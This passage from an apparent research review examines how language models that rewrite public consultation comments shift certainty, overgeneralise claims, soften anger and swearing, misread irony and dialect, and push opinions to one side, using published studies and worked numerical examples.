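Llama 3.3 70B raised the certainty of scientific sentences about as often as it lowered it, but it changed the certainty in 64% of paraphrases, more than any other model. Someone checking a batch of comments might miss such changes if they compared only the average certainty before and after. On X-ray sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced in science, where it tended to keep researchers' own framing, such as "We find", while other models wrote that scientists "have discovered" something. On X-ray sentences, it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.

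### Repeated rewriting, longer texts and larger models

A consultation may rewrite a comment and then summarise the rewrite, so a hedge such as "maybe" can be lost at either step. Belem and colleagues tested a simpler chain, in which each model paraphrased its own previous output up to five times. In science, nearly all the distortion came from the first paraphrase. In medicine, upward shifts kept accumulating, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of upward shifts rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. Downward shifts hardly increased.

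This can happen gradually, as it did with one X-ray sentence. The original said there "could be" fluid around the lungs, a paraphrase said fluid "may be present", and a later one said it was present. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many tentative words as the scientific ones (4.84 per hundred words against 1.54), so the models had more tentativeness left to reduce after the first round. This could explain the pattern, but the two kinds of text also differ in many other ways.

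Distortion was less frequent in longer texts. When the models paraphrased or summarised 500 research abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15.0–24.8% of the claims that the judge could match between versions. But the changes were more one-sided than in single sentences, with 3.1 to 11.3 upward shifts for each downward one. In complete X-ray findings, the rate of changed certainty was 2–5%. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they haven't checked this version of the judge against human readers.

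Larger models distorted less in some cases. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano, at 46.1% against 44.3%, but its errors tended in the opposite direction. In science news, it softened findings about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, most of its shifts were again towards certainty. An organiser therefore can't predict the direction of the errors from the model alone, and would need to test it on the kind of text it will rewrite.

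### Why models might change certainty

Belem and colleagues suggest several causes, most of which they did not test. A scientific finding is a general claim, and a model may have seen similar claims in training and reuse their wording, hedged or not. An X-ray report describes one patient about whom the model has no other information, so it has less familiar wording to reuse. Models may also have learned the conventions of each genre, including science journalism's preference for confident claims. Finally, the later stages of training may reward answers that sound decisive.

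The researchers tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. For each scientific finding, they asked the models whether they supported it and how sure they were, then compared the answers with how the rewrite had changed the finding's certainty. They found no meaningful relationship.

Models may also be poor at telling one hedge from another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, gave 13 models tasks from 11 datasets and noted the hedges in their answers. They estimated how confident a model was in each hedged sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. The models' confidence differed only slightly from hedge to hedge, and their confidence when using a particular hedge varied between tasks. The models ranked hedges in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but mainly because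 sentences with no hedge were so different from the rest. Without those sentences, the average correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

Liu and Cohan studied the hedges models used in their own answers, so their findings may not apply to paraphrasing. A model that treats "perhaps" and "probably" as near synonyms might swap them in a paraphrase, but a model can also copy a resident's "perhaps" without having a stable sense of what it means.

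### Claims that become too broad

A rewrite can overstate a claim without making it sound more certain, by applying it to more people, a longer period or a decision that the writer never mentioned. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of research abstracts and 600 of full articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion, which the table illustrates with invented comments.

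| What the summary does | Comment | Over-general restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a whole category where the original described particular cases | "Two lads on the 14 were shouting at my nan." | "Young people on the bus intimidate older passengers." |
| Changes the past tense to the present | "The 14 was late every day last week." | "The 14 is late every day." |
| Turns a description into a recommendation | "A shuttle worked in my sister's town." | "The council should introduce a shuttle." |

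Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion of one of these kinds. When asked simply to summarise the abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B included one in 89 of its 100 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and DeepSeek in 46. These models were current in March 2025, and most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, twice that of the abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5's count of 41 was just high enough to be significant.

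The models also did worse than people. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical audience. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is when an outcome is common. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 76% of the models' summaries would have, which is less than double.

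Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim without judging whether the evidence justified it, so some of the broader claims may be true. The past tense may matter more in a consultation than in a medical summary. A resident who says that the 14 bus was late last week has reported a fact that the council can check against its records. A rewrite that says "the 14 is late every day" may be untrue.

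A model can broaden a claim while making it more tentative. One abstract reported that surgical patients who took aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. "Suggests" is more tentative than the original, but the claim now covers future patients and drops the 90-day limit. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the over-general claims contained hedges like this one.

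In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. In Belem and colleagues' tests, by contrast, prompts that asked models to preserve meaning or certainty reduced distortion without eliminating it. The results also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At the least random setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion, most of it upward. They measured different properties in different models, so both results could be right. An organiser who lowers the temperature to keep claims narrow could make them sound more certain.

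### Hedges that a polite rewrite adds

These experiments used research findings, which are rarely blunt, so they can't show much about how models treat a blunt complaint. The messages in Soumik and colleagues' test of Apple's writing tools are closer to everyday speech. The researchers measured emotion and did not count hedges, but they printed many of the original messages beside their rewrites. These examples come from the messages labelled as angry.

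| Original | Setting | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "I am feeling grouchy." | Rewrite | "I'm feeling a bit grumpy today." |
| "I know it's so difficult" | Professional | "I understand that it can be particularly challenging" |
| "I feel kind of appalled" | Concise | "I'm appalled" |
| "I think it's the easiest time of year to feel dissatisfied." | Professional | "The most opportune time of year to experience dissatisfaction is during the winter months." |

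The tools added qualifications to the first two messages and removed them from the others. In the last message, "Professional" dropped "I think" and added a season that the writer hadn't mentioned.

"A bit" makes the grumpiness milder, but the writer sounds just as sure of being grumpy. "Can be" changes the claim itself, since something that can be difficult is sometimes easy. In the same message, the rewrite also changed "feel you have been wronged" to "perceive yourself as having been unjustly treated", which sounds more sceptical about whether anyone was wronged, even though "feel" and "perceive" could pass as synonyms.

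Politeness doesn't require this doubt. "The driver skips our stop after eight. Could someone please speak to him?" is courteous and completely certain. "The driver may be skipping our stop after eight" is also courteous, but it presents something the resident knows as a suspicion. A resident who chooses "may" to be tactful accepts the risk that the council will take it literally, but when a model adds the word, the resident has no chance to object.

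A single rewriting habit can firm up one comment and soften another. Suppose that a model restates every factual complaint in a mildly cautious way, beginning with "It appears that". It receives these two invented comments:

> Might be wrong but maybe the driver's skipping our stop after eight?? My neighbour reckons so anyway.

> The driver SKIPS our stop after eight. I have stood at my window and watched him do it.

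The rewrite turns both comments into "It appears that the driver is skipping the stop after 8 p.m." This makes the neighbour's theory sound better founded than it was, and the eyewitness's report less so. Software that groups similar comments would then treat them as two equally good reports of the same problem. An official who wanted to confirm the problem would not know which resident to call, because the rewrite removed both the mention of the window and the difference in certainty.

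### From research findings to residents' opinions

Belem and colleagues tested only English sentences from science and medicine, and they expect the results to vary with the subject. Like an X-ray report, a resident's report about one bus stop concerns something particular that the model probably knows nothing about. By their explanation, the model should then have fewer familiar phrases to substitute, so the rates would be closer to the lower ones for medicine. But radiologists follow conventions for expressing doubt, whereas a resident may express it with two question marks or "reckons", which a model could remove as informal.

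The mix of comments could reverse the overall direction of the shift. Suppose a model firms up 60% of tentative comments and softens 35% of firm ones, both within the ranges for scientific sentences. With 100 comments of each kind, it would firm up 60 and soften 35. If 40 comments were tentative and 160 were firm, at the same rates it would firm up 24 and soften 56. A consultation about a ten-year-old grievance might well receive more definite statements than guesses, so organisers shouldn't assume that certainty will mostly increase because it did in rewrites of research findings.

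In opinions, "I think" doesn't always express doubt. In "I think the new route misses the dialysis clinic", it signals that a fact needs checking. In "I think the orange benches are hideous", the writer may be entirely sure and use "I think" mainly to acknowledge that other people like orange. Deleting it from the second comment makes the comment blunter but doesn't mislead the council. The certainty scores for scientific findings can't separate these uses, because a finding is nearly always a claim that evidence could support or refute.

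Some evidence comes from lay people's opinions. A grammar correction removed "perhaps" from the student essay, which argued about public policy, and Apple's tool deleted "I think" from a personal message. These examples show that rewriting can remove tentativeness from more than research findings, but not how often it does. To estimate that for residents, researchers would need to rewrite real comments and, ideally, ask the writers how sure they had been.

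Such a test would also have to use whole comments. Belem and colleagues' most reliable results come from single sentences, in which the hedge sits beside the claim it qualifies. Residents often express their doubt elsewhere in the comment. The dialysis patient's daughter or son, for example, might write "The new route misses the clinic" and add two sentences later, "unless I've got the map upside down". A model could paraphrase the claim accurately but lose the doubt by cutting the later remark as a joke.

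## Experiments on swearing, irony and dialect

Rewrites usually remove swearing on purpose, whereas they may drop a joke or a "maybe" by accident. Researchers use the term text detoxification for rewriting offensive text so that it no longer offends but keeps its meaning and fluency. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video service that rewrites abusive words so that children can watch. A consultation that makes comments polite does much the same, but its readers may need to know what the swearing conveyed.

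### What detoxification scores reward

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) sets out the score that the organisers of a detoxification competition used:

J = F × (0.4 × S₁ + 0.6 × S₂) × N

F is fluency and N is freedom from toxicity. S₁ is the semantic similarity between the rewrite and the original, and S₂ is the similarity between the rewrite and a polite version written by a person. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a very low value for any of them sharply lowers the total.

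Suppose a resident writes "Fix the damn bus stop, we've been asking for TEN YEARS", and the person's polite version is "Please repair the bus stop." One model writes "Fix the bus stop. We've been asking for ten years." Another writes "Please repair the stop." Give both full marks for fluency and non-toxicity, and assume that the first has similarities of 0.90 to the original and 0.70 to the polite version, while the second has 0.70 and 0.95. The scores are

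(0.4 × 0.90) + (0.6 × 0.70) = 0.78

(0.4 × 0.70) + (0.6 × 0.95) = 0.85

The second rewrite wins, although it leaves out the ten years and all the impatience. A more careful polite version would have kept the ten years, so the result depends a lot on who wrote the rewrite.

The toxicity part of the score doesn't discourage excessive softening either. Under the rules that Protasov and colleagues propose, a rewrite gets zero if it is more toxic than the original and full marks if it is at least as neutral as the human rewrite, however bland it is. The people who judged rewrites for their main dataset answered questions about fluency, whether the meaning had survived, and which text was more toxic, but none about how forceful the texts were.

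*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that a score for preserved content should penalise a change of style less than an unrelated change of content. That makes sense when the change of style is intended. In a consultation, it would make the score even less likely to reveal that a furious comment had become mild.

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to neutralise 800 news texts. The anger score fell by about 29%, from 0.34 to 0.24, while similarity to the originals averaged 0.846. The correlation between similarity and the amount of emotional stimulation removed was practically zero (−0.039). Inoshita concludes that a system can reduce emotion without sacrificing meaning. The near-zero correlation also implies that an organiser who looks only at similarity could tell almost nothing about how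 much emotion a rewrite had removed.

Neutral rewriting made world news hardly any less stimulating, because words such as "explosion" and "attack" were needed to describe what had happened. By analogy, a comment about missed dialysis appointments should keep more of its intensity than one that relies on "damn" and capital letters. The neutral versions were also harder to read, with the average score on a standard readability test falling from 39.9 to 30.2. Organisers who rewrite comments to make them more readable should check that the new versions are easier to read.

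### Swearing at a person and swearing for emphasis

"The transport officer is a bloody idiot" insults a person, while the swear word in "Fix the bloody bus" only shows impatience. A rule that removes "bloody" from both comments doesn't distinguish an attack on a member of staff from a complaint about a service.

*Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces* (2021) includes a German tweet that translates as "I must not fuck this up!!!" The researchers replaced the swear word to make "I must not mess this up!!!" Both sentences express the same intention, and neither attacks anyone, but in the original the writer sounds more worried about failing.

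Software often has trouble with this distinction. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) treats harmless profanity as a difficult case for abuse detectors. In *Ruddit* (2021), a study of offensiveness in Reddit comments, models predicted people's ratings less well when the comments contained no swear words, which suggests that the models relied on those words. The two sets of ratings covered different ranges, so the comparison is imperfect. A filter that relies on swear words could send the bus comment for detoxification because of its "damn" and let through "People from that estate shouldn't get a say."

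Sometimes the swear word also expresses an accusation. "This consultation is bullshit" means that the council has already decided and is only pretending to ask. Changing it to "I have concerns about this consultation" loses the accusation, because the concerns could be about something as minor as the font size. A polite rewrite would have to state the accusation explicitly, for example as "I think the council has already made its decision."

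### Notepad-style rewriting and the Emotion Drift Index

Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, propose rewriting harmful comments instead of deleting them. They used Microsoft's Phi-3 model to rewrite over 15,000 texts from each of two collections, imitating the four tones that the Notepad text editor offers. The collections were HateXplain, which contains social media posts labelled for hate speech, and Toxic Comment, which contains online comments labelled for insults, threats and other abuse. A classifier assigned each text one of six emotions before and after rewriting.

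To measure the change, they gave each emotion a fixed position in a space with three dimensions: how pleasant it is, how aroused a person feels, and how much in control. If v(e) is the position of the original's emotion and v(e′) that of the rewrite's, the drift for one text is

ED = ‖v(e) − v(e′)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two positions. The Emotion Drift Index (EDI) is the average over all the texts.

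| Tone | Emotion label changed, HateXplain | Emotion label changed, Toxic Comment | EDI, Toxic Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 57.6% | 57.4% | 1.12 |
| Casual | 59.9% | 65.6% | 1.24 |
| Humorous | 63.4% | 70.5% | 1.33 |
| Inspirational | 62.7% | 76.4% | 1.82 |

Formal rewriting, the closest to a standard-register paraphrase, changed the fewest labels, but still more than half. Of the 6,529 HateXplain posts that the classifier labelled angry, 40% were still angry after formal rewriting. Another 31% became "surprise", a category that includes confusion and curiosity. Formal versions of angry posts may sound like enquiries, but the classifier had to choose one of six emotions even for neutral text, so some of these rewrites may have expressed no emotion.

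Rewriting in an inspirational tone turned 86% of the angry comments in the Toxic Comment collection into happy ones, as measured by the classifier. It is hard to see how a comment could keep its meaning through that change. Hasan and colleagues assert that the meaning survived, but they did not measure it.

The index also doesn't show whether a rewrite makes the writer sound milder, which is the change that matters most here. It places anger, annoyance and disapproval at a single point, so if "I am DONE waiting for that damn bus" became "I am annoyed about the bus", the drift would be zero. When the emotion does change category, the index measures only the distance, so an angry comment that becomes happy scores the same as a happy one that becomes angry.

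### When softening protects the reader

Moderators read abusive comments all day to decide which ones a platform should delete, and softer wording might spare them some distress. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 80 people who acted as moderators for an invented Korean news site. Each judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. GPT-4o suggested milder substitutes for the offensive expressions only, such as "embarrassing moment" for a country's "downfall".

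Participants who saw the original wording rated the hateful comments 3.94 out of 5 for severity, while those who saw paraphrases rated them 3.66. The two groups decided correctly about equally often (79% and 80% of the time), and the difference in how many hateful comments they caught was not significant. Readers of the paraphrases could still tell what kind of comment they were reading, but they underestimated how bad it was. This matters little to a moderator who only has to choose between "delete" and "keep", but it is a problem for an official who wants to know how angry residents are.

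Another group saw paraphrases with the target of the hate hidden, and could click to reveal the target and the original comment. They still rated the comments at only 3.58, so letting readers click to see the original may not be enough to convey its force. One participant in the paraphrase group suspected that the originals were harsher, but told herself that she was "over-interpreting the comments".

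Park and colleagues found no improvement in mood or fatigue, even though 75% of the paraphrase group thought the softer wording had protected them. Reading the paraphrases also took longer, about 26 minutes on average compared with 18. Most participants were in their twenties and few had moderated before, so professionals might respond differently. Council staff who read abuse about themselves deserve some protection too, but this experiment is only weak evidence that paraphrases would provide it.

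### Irony

A paraphrase of an ironic comment can fail in two ways. Suppose a resident writes:

> Genius move, closing the only stop near the clinic. The patients can fly there.

A model that takes the ironic comment literally might write "I support closing the stop near the clinic", which reverses the stance. A model that recognises the irony might write "I oppose closing the stop near the clinic because patients need it." This keeps the stance but drops the scorn and the suggestion that the planners hadn't thought about the patients at all.

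Taking irony literally matters even to an organiser who ignores strength of feeling. If 52 people oppose a closure and 48 support it, misreading three ironic opponents as supporters changes the count to 49 against and 51 for. Each mistake changes the difference by two because it moves a comment from one side to the other.

It is less clear how strong a paraphrase of an ironic comment should be. *Muting the Meaning* (Dews and Winner, 1995) found that people judged ironic criticism less harsh than the same criticism stated literally. *Salting a Wound or Sugaring a Pill* (Colston, 1997) found that irony could make condemnation stronger. Both seem possible, since "Genius move" can be a friendly tease or an expression of contempt depending on who says it to whom. A model that sees two sentences from a stranger has little evidence of which is meant, so it would be safer to keep the words than to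 convert them into a degree of opposition.

In *Sarcasm SIGN*, Peled and Reichart (2017) collected about 3,000 sarcastic tweets and had five people restate each one without the sarcasm. They then trained translation systems to do the same. The systems had similar word-overlap scores, but human judges thought the one designed to handle sentiment words was better at conveying the right meaning and polarity. Such a difference can have little effect on a word-overlap score, because changing "love" to "hate" replaces only one word.

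That software is much older than today's language models. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tested more recent ones, including GPT-4, and found that they recognised sarcasm less well than smaller models trained to detect it. Newer models may have closed that gap. *SarcasmBench* tested recognition, and a model that recognises irony can still paraphrase it badly. Neither study used comments from a consultation, where the irony often depends on local knowledge, such as how many earlier bus plans were never carried out.

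The Notepad-style experiment may contain some accidental evidence about mockery. The classifier labelled 6,166 of the HateXplain posts happy, which is surprising in a collection built to study hate. After formal rewriting, it labelled 904 of these angry. Some may have been jeering posts whose hostility became explicit when the rewriting removed the laughter, but the change may only show that the classifier was unreliable.

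### What dialect grammar adds

Some features of African American English that look informal indicate time or frequency. The invented comments in the table show what a standard-English version has to add to keep that information.

| Comment | Too flat | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "They BEEN cut that route." | "They have cut that route." | "They cut that route a long time ago." |
| "The 14 be late." | "The 14 is late." | "The 14 is usually late." |
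| "Ain't nobody told us nothing." | "We did not receive information." | "Nobody told us anything at all." |

In the first comment, the stress on "been" places the event in the distant past, unlike the unstressed "been" in the bus comment. Speakers show the difference with their voices, while writers may use capitals or leave the reader to work it out. A rewrite that removes capitals can therefore remove grammatical information as well as emphasis.

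Even people miss this. In *Carrying the New Wave into Syntax*, John Rickford (1975) asked participants whether a woman was still married if somebody said she "BEEN married". Nearly all the Black participants said yes, but only about a third of the white participants did. The rest presumably thought it meant she used to be married.

As in the court reporters' test, "be" marks a habit, so changing it to "is" in "The 14 is late" turns a complaint about the service into a remark about this morning. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, note that models may accept "He be working" as valid and still describe it as a "relaxed" version of standard English. A model that understood "be" as relaxed standard English would have no reason to add "usually" to preserve the habitual meaning.

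Negative concord, the use of several negative words for a single negation, is ordinary grammar in AAE, so "They didn't tell us nothing" need not be emphatic. Putting "ain't" before "nobody" often does add emphasis, which is why the table has "at all". Adding "at all" to every sentence with negative concord would make some residents sound angrier than they were.

### Do models "correct" AAE?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers started with 17,495 tweets from accounts that earlier work had linked to African American users. Gemini 3 Flash translated the tweets into standard English and then back into African American English. Excluding 16 failed translations left 17,479 tweets, each in three versions.

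First, the models labelled the versions positive, negative or neutral. If a tweet and its standard translation get different labels, the model may be reacting to the dialect, or the translation may have changed the meaning. To separate the two, the researchers defined a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance:

cDGI = Pr(y_AAE = y_standard | y_AAE = y_back)

Here y is the label a model gives to each version, and "back" is the tweet after it has been converted out of AAE and back again. The measure uses only cases where the two AAE versions get the same label and native speakers found the "back" version natural. It was 0.87 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the label differed between dialects in 13% to 48% of these cases. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 also often gave two AAE versions of a tweet different labels, which suggests they were generally erratic on this task.

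The researchers then split the tweets and compared the probabilities that models assigned to AAE and standard English endings after an AAE opening. All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard ending. The difference was largest for negative concord. Spelling may explain part of this. One tweet has "Upp" for "up", and a model will assign a low probability to an unusual spelling regardless of dialect.

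When the models chose between the endings directly, four of the six favoured standard English. This result depended on where the researchers cut the sentences, and every model chose the AAE ending most of the time with at least one other cutting point. The researchers attribute the reversal to awkward joins between mismatched halves, and rely mainly on the probabilities, which were stable.

None of these tests involved rewriting a comment. The results make it plausible that a model asked for a light edit would shift the wording towards standard English, but they don't show how much meaning or force the comment would lose.

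### Would the translation check notice lost emphasis?

The corpus contains thousands of rewrites from AAE into standard English. The researchers had three native speakers of AAE check 2,000 of them for whether the standard version had the same meaning and preserved the sentiment. All three gave the same answer about meaning in 91.3% of cases, though this figure measures their agreement with one another, not the share of rewrites they considered faithful.

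Their questions would probably not reveal a loss of force. In one tweet, the writer complains that a social media timeline has nothing but "bull ish bull ish n more bull ish", which is translated as "nonsense, nonsense, and more nonsense". An annotator could reasonably answer that both versions have the same meaning and are negative, but most readers would find the original ruder and more fed up.

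The automatic check is even less informative about this, because its similarity score of 0.95 compares the original tweet with the version translated back into AAE, not with the standard version in between. A model that turned "BEEN cut" into "cut a long time ago" could restore the "BEEN" when translating back, but it could also add or remove swearing in the process.

A separate sentiment classifier labeled 3,392 of the original tweets positive, compared with 4,440 of the standard English translations, an increase of 31%. Either the translations were more positive than the tweets, or the classifier rated the same message more positively once it was in standard English. To find out which, researchers would have to ask AAE speakers how forceful each version sounds.

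### Steering a model towards AAE

The researchers' remedy changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted the activations for standard openings from those for matching AAE openings and averaged the differences, which gave a direction from standard English towards AAE in each layer of the model. They then found the four layers that most affected the preference and added the direction there:

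h′ = h + βwv

In this formula, h is the original activation, v the direction, w the weight given to that layer, and β the overall strength. The model needs no further training.

Steering increased how often models chose the AAE ending for an AAE opening by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 5 to 10 for a prompt containing examples. Phi-4's rate rose from 39.3% to 58.3%. Three AAE speakers from the research team compared 200 pairs of steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. They thought the steered one matched the dialect better in 73.0% of judgements and the ordinary one in 9.8%. They found the AAE exaggerated in 35.2% of the ordinary continuations and 5.1% of the steered ones. So simply telling a model to keep a resident's dialect might produce a caricature.

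Steering requires access to a model's internals, which organisers don't have if they use a commercial chatbot. It could help a model leave the grammar of an AAE comment alone when correcting only the spelling, but it wouldn't teach a model to translate "be late" as "usually late" in a standard-English rewrite.

### Unequal losses and the risk of leaving dialect alone

The same instruction to write politely can affect groups of residents very differently. A comment already in standard English may need two small edits, while one in AAE may need a change in every clause, and each change may remove a date, some emphasis or the sense that something happens regularly. If the neighbourhood that opposes a bus plan has more AAE speakers than the one that supports it, the rewrite will weaken the opponents' comments more and affect the total as described earlier.

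Filters can add to this. Hasan and colleagues' design detects harmful comments and rewrites only those. Suppose two groups of 100 residents write equally angry comments, and the filter flags 15 from one group and 30 from the other. Even if the rewriting treats all flagged comments alike, twice as many of the second group's comments lose their anger.

That ratio is plausible. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in AAE.

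These biases are also the best argument for translating dialect. If software will sort or summarise the comments, it may handle an AAE comment worse than its standard version. The differing sentiment labels in the 2026 tests are one sign of this. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all seven models also answered questions less accurately when the questions were in AAE. In social science, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. A language model had converted the questions into AAE, so conversion errors may account for some of the loss. Developers have since replaced these models.

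Dialect can also affect how models judge the writer. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that models matched speakers of African American English (AAE) with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English, without any mention of race. A model that summarises a consultation could, in principle, similarly treat an AAE speaker's evidence as less credible.

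Residents may have their own views about which risk they would rather take. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE.

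## What happens in consultations and deliberation systems

A model can reword every comment in a consultation without changing what the council decides. The change matters only if it is still present after the later steps and reaches the officials. Hardly any research follows comments through to a decision, but several studies cover individual steps.

### Edits that push opinions to one side

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families edit people's writing on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models either improved posts from Twitter or turned single-sentence arguments from the web into posts. The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, but the edits still tended to shift the opinion in the text, usually towards the same side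 regardless of who wrote it.

To measure this, the researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, a classifier converted human-written texts into vectors and averaged the vectors of those in favour and of those against. It then compared a new text with the two averages, and gave it a higher score the closer it was to the "in favour" one. The final score combined five such classifiers, with more weight for the more accurate ones. Together they put 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the arguments on the right side. If x is the score of the original and y that of the edit, the shift is

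β = y − x

One writer remarked sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly", and added a feminist hashtag. In Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite, advocating for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

The score is the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so a calm supporter and a passionate one can both get 0.97. The 26-point increase therefore doesn't measure how much more committed the writer sounds. Sarcasm probably made the original harder to classify, and removing it made the stance more obvious. No human readers judged how strong the two versions sounded.

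Changes of side are easier to interpret. The main analysis leaves them out because a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their own view. When an organiser rewrites comments after people submit them, participants don't have that chance to reject a rewrite. For a consultation, these may therefore be the most important figures in the study. The table gives the percentage of texts that changed side, according to the classifiers, for a small open model and the one proprietary model. The last two rows come from the arguments and the others from the posts.

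| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
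| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Suppose 100 people support feminism and 100 oppose it. At these rates, Gemma's edits would turn the tie into about 160 to 40, and GPT-5.6 Luna's into 118 to 82.

The true rates are probably lower. The researchers started with posts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and on feminism the classifiers get about 18% of posts wrong, so some edits that preserved a post's stance would appear to change it. Polishing also tends to make a post more cheerful. If supporters' posts tend to be more cheerful than opponents', the classifiers could mistake a change of tone for a change of stance. When the researchers added political viewpoints to Gemma's instructions, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. So the score does respond to opinion, but tone could still account for part of the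 shift.

Other rewrites clearly reversed the writer's position. One writer mocked a United Nations post about melting ice with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B turned this into a sincere warning with the hashtag "ClimateAction". Llama 3.1 8B replaced a hashtag calling abortion murder with "ProChoice".

An organiser can't reliably predict the direction of bias in a model's edits by asking the model for its opinion. Across models and topics, stated opinions correlated only moderately with editing bias (r = 0.41). On atheism, models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. The prompts asked for an improved, more engaging or more polished post, and none asked for politeness, so a consultation's rewrite step could produce a different bias.

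### How a small shift can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts and change their minds. They started from a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people repeatedly average their own starting opinion with the opinions of those around them. In the extended version, person i's opinion at the next step is

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ(t)

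Here xᵢ(0) is the person's starting opinion and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on it. Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i, and each person's incoming influences add up to 1. In the original model, yⱼ is simply person j's opinion. In the extension, it is the opinion that readers see after a language model has edited the post, yⱼ = f(xⱼ). The simplest version of the edit is

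f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the edit leaves unchanged and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion gets through. Every other opinion moves towards ν, and the gap between any two people shrinks to m times its size. An edit like this can therefore introduce a bias and narrow the range at once.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, discuss a bus plan in writing, and each reads only the other's messages. Ana starts at 0.2 and Ben at 0.6, so their average is 0.4, slightly against the plan. Both have a stubbornness of 0.25. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.9, the edit is f(x) = 0.8x + 0.18, so Ana's first message reads as 0.34 and Ben's as 0.66. The average that readers see is 0.5, so one round of editing introduces a bias of 0.1.

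Each neighbour now reads the other's edited message:

Ana: (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.75 × 0.66) = 0.545

Ben: (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.75 × 0.34) = 0.405

Their real average has risen to 0.475. They write again, the model edits again, and the average goes to 0.52, then 0.547, and eventually settles at 0.5875. Without the edits it would have stayed at 0.4. The bias has grown by a factor of

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.15) = 1.875

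This formula applies when everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The factor can be less than 1. With a stubbornness of 0.5, it would be 0.83, so the final change in opinion would be smaller than the bias from a single edit.

An official who read Ana and Ben's last edited messages would see an average of 0.65, although the neighbours' actual views average 0.5875. Most of the difference between 0.65 and 0.4 comes from the neighbours changing their minds, and the rest comes from the latest edit.

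Many consultations have no such loop, because residents comment once and never see what others wrote. In those consultations, the official would see 0.5 while the residents stayed at 0.4. The loop matters more in online deliberations where participants read or vote on restated comments.

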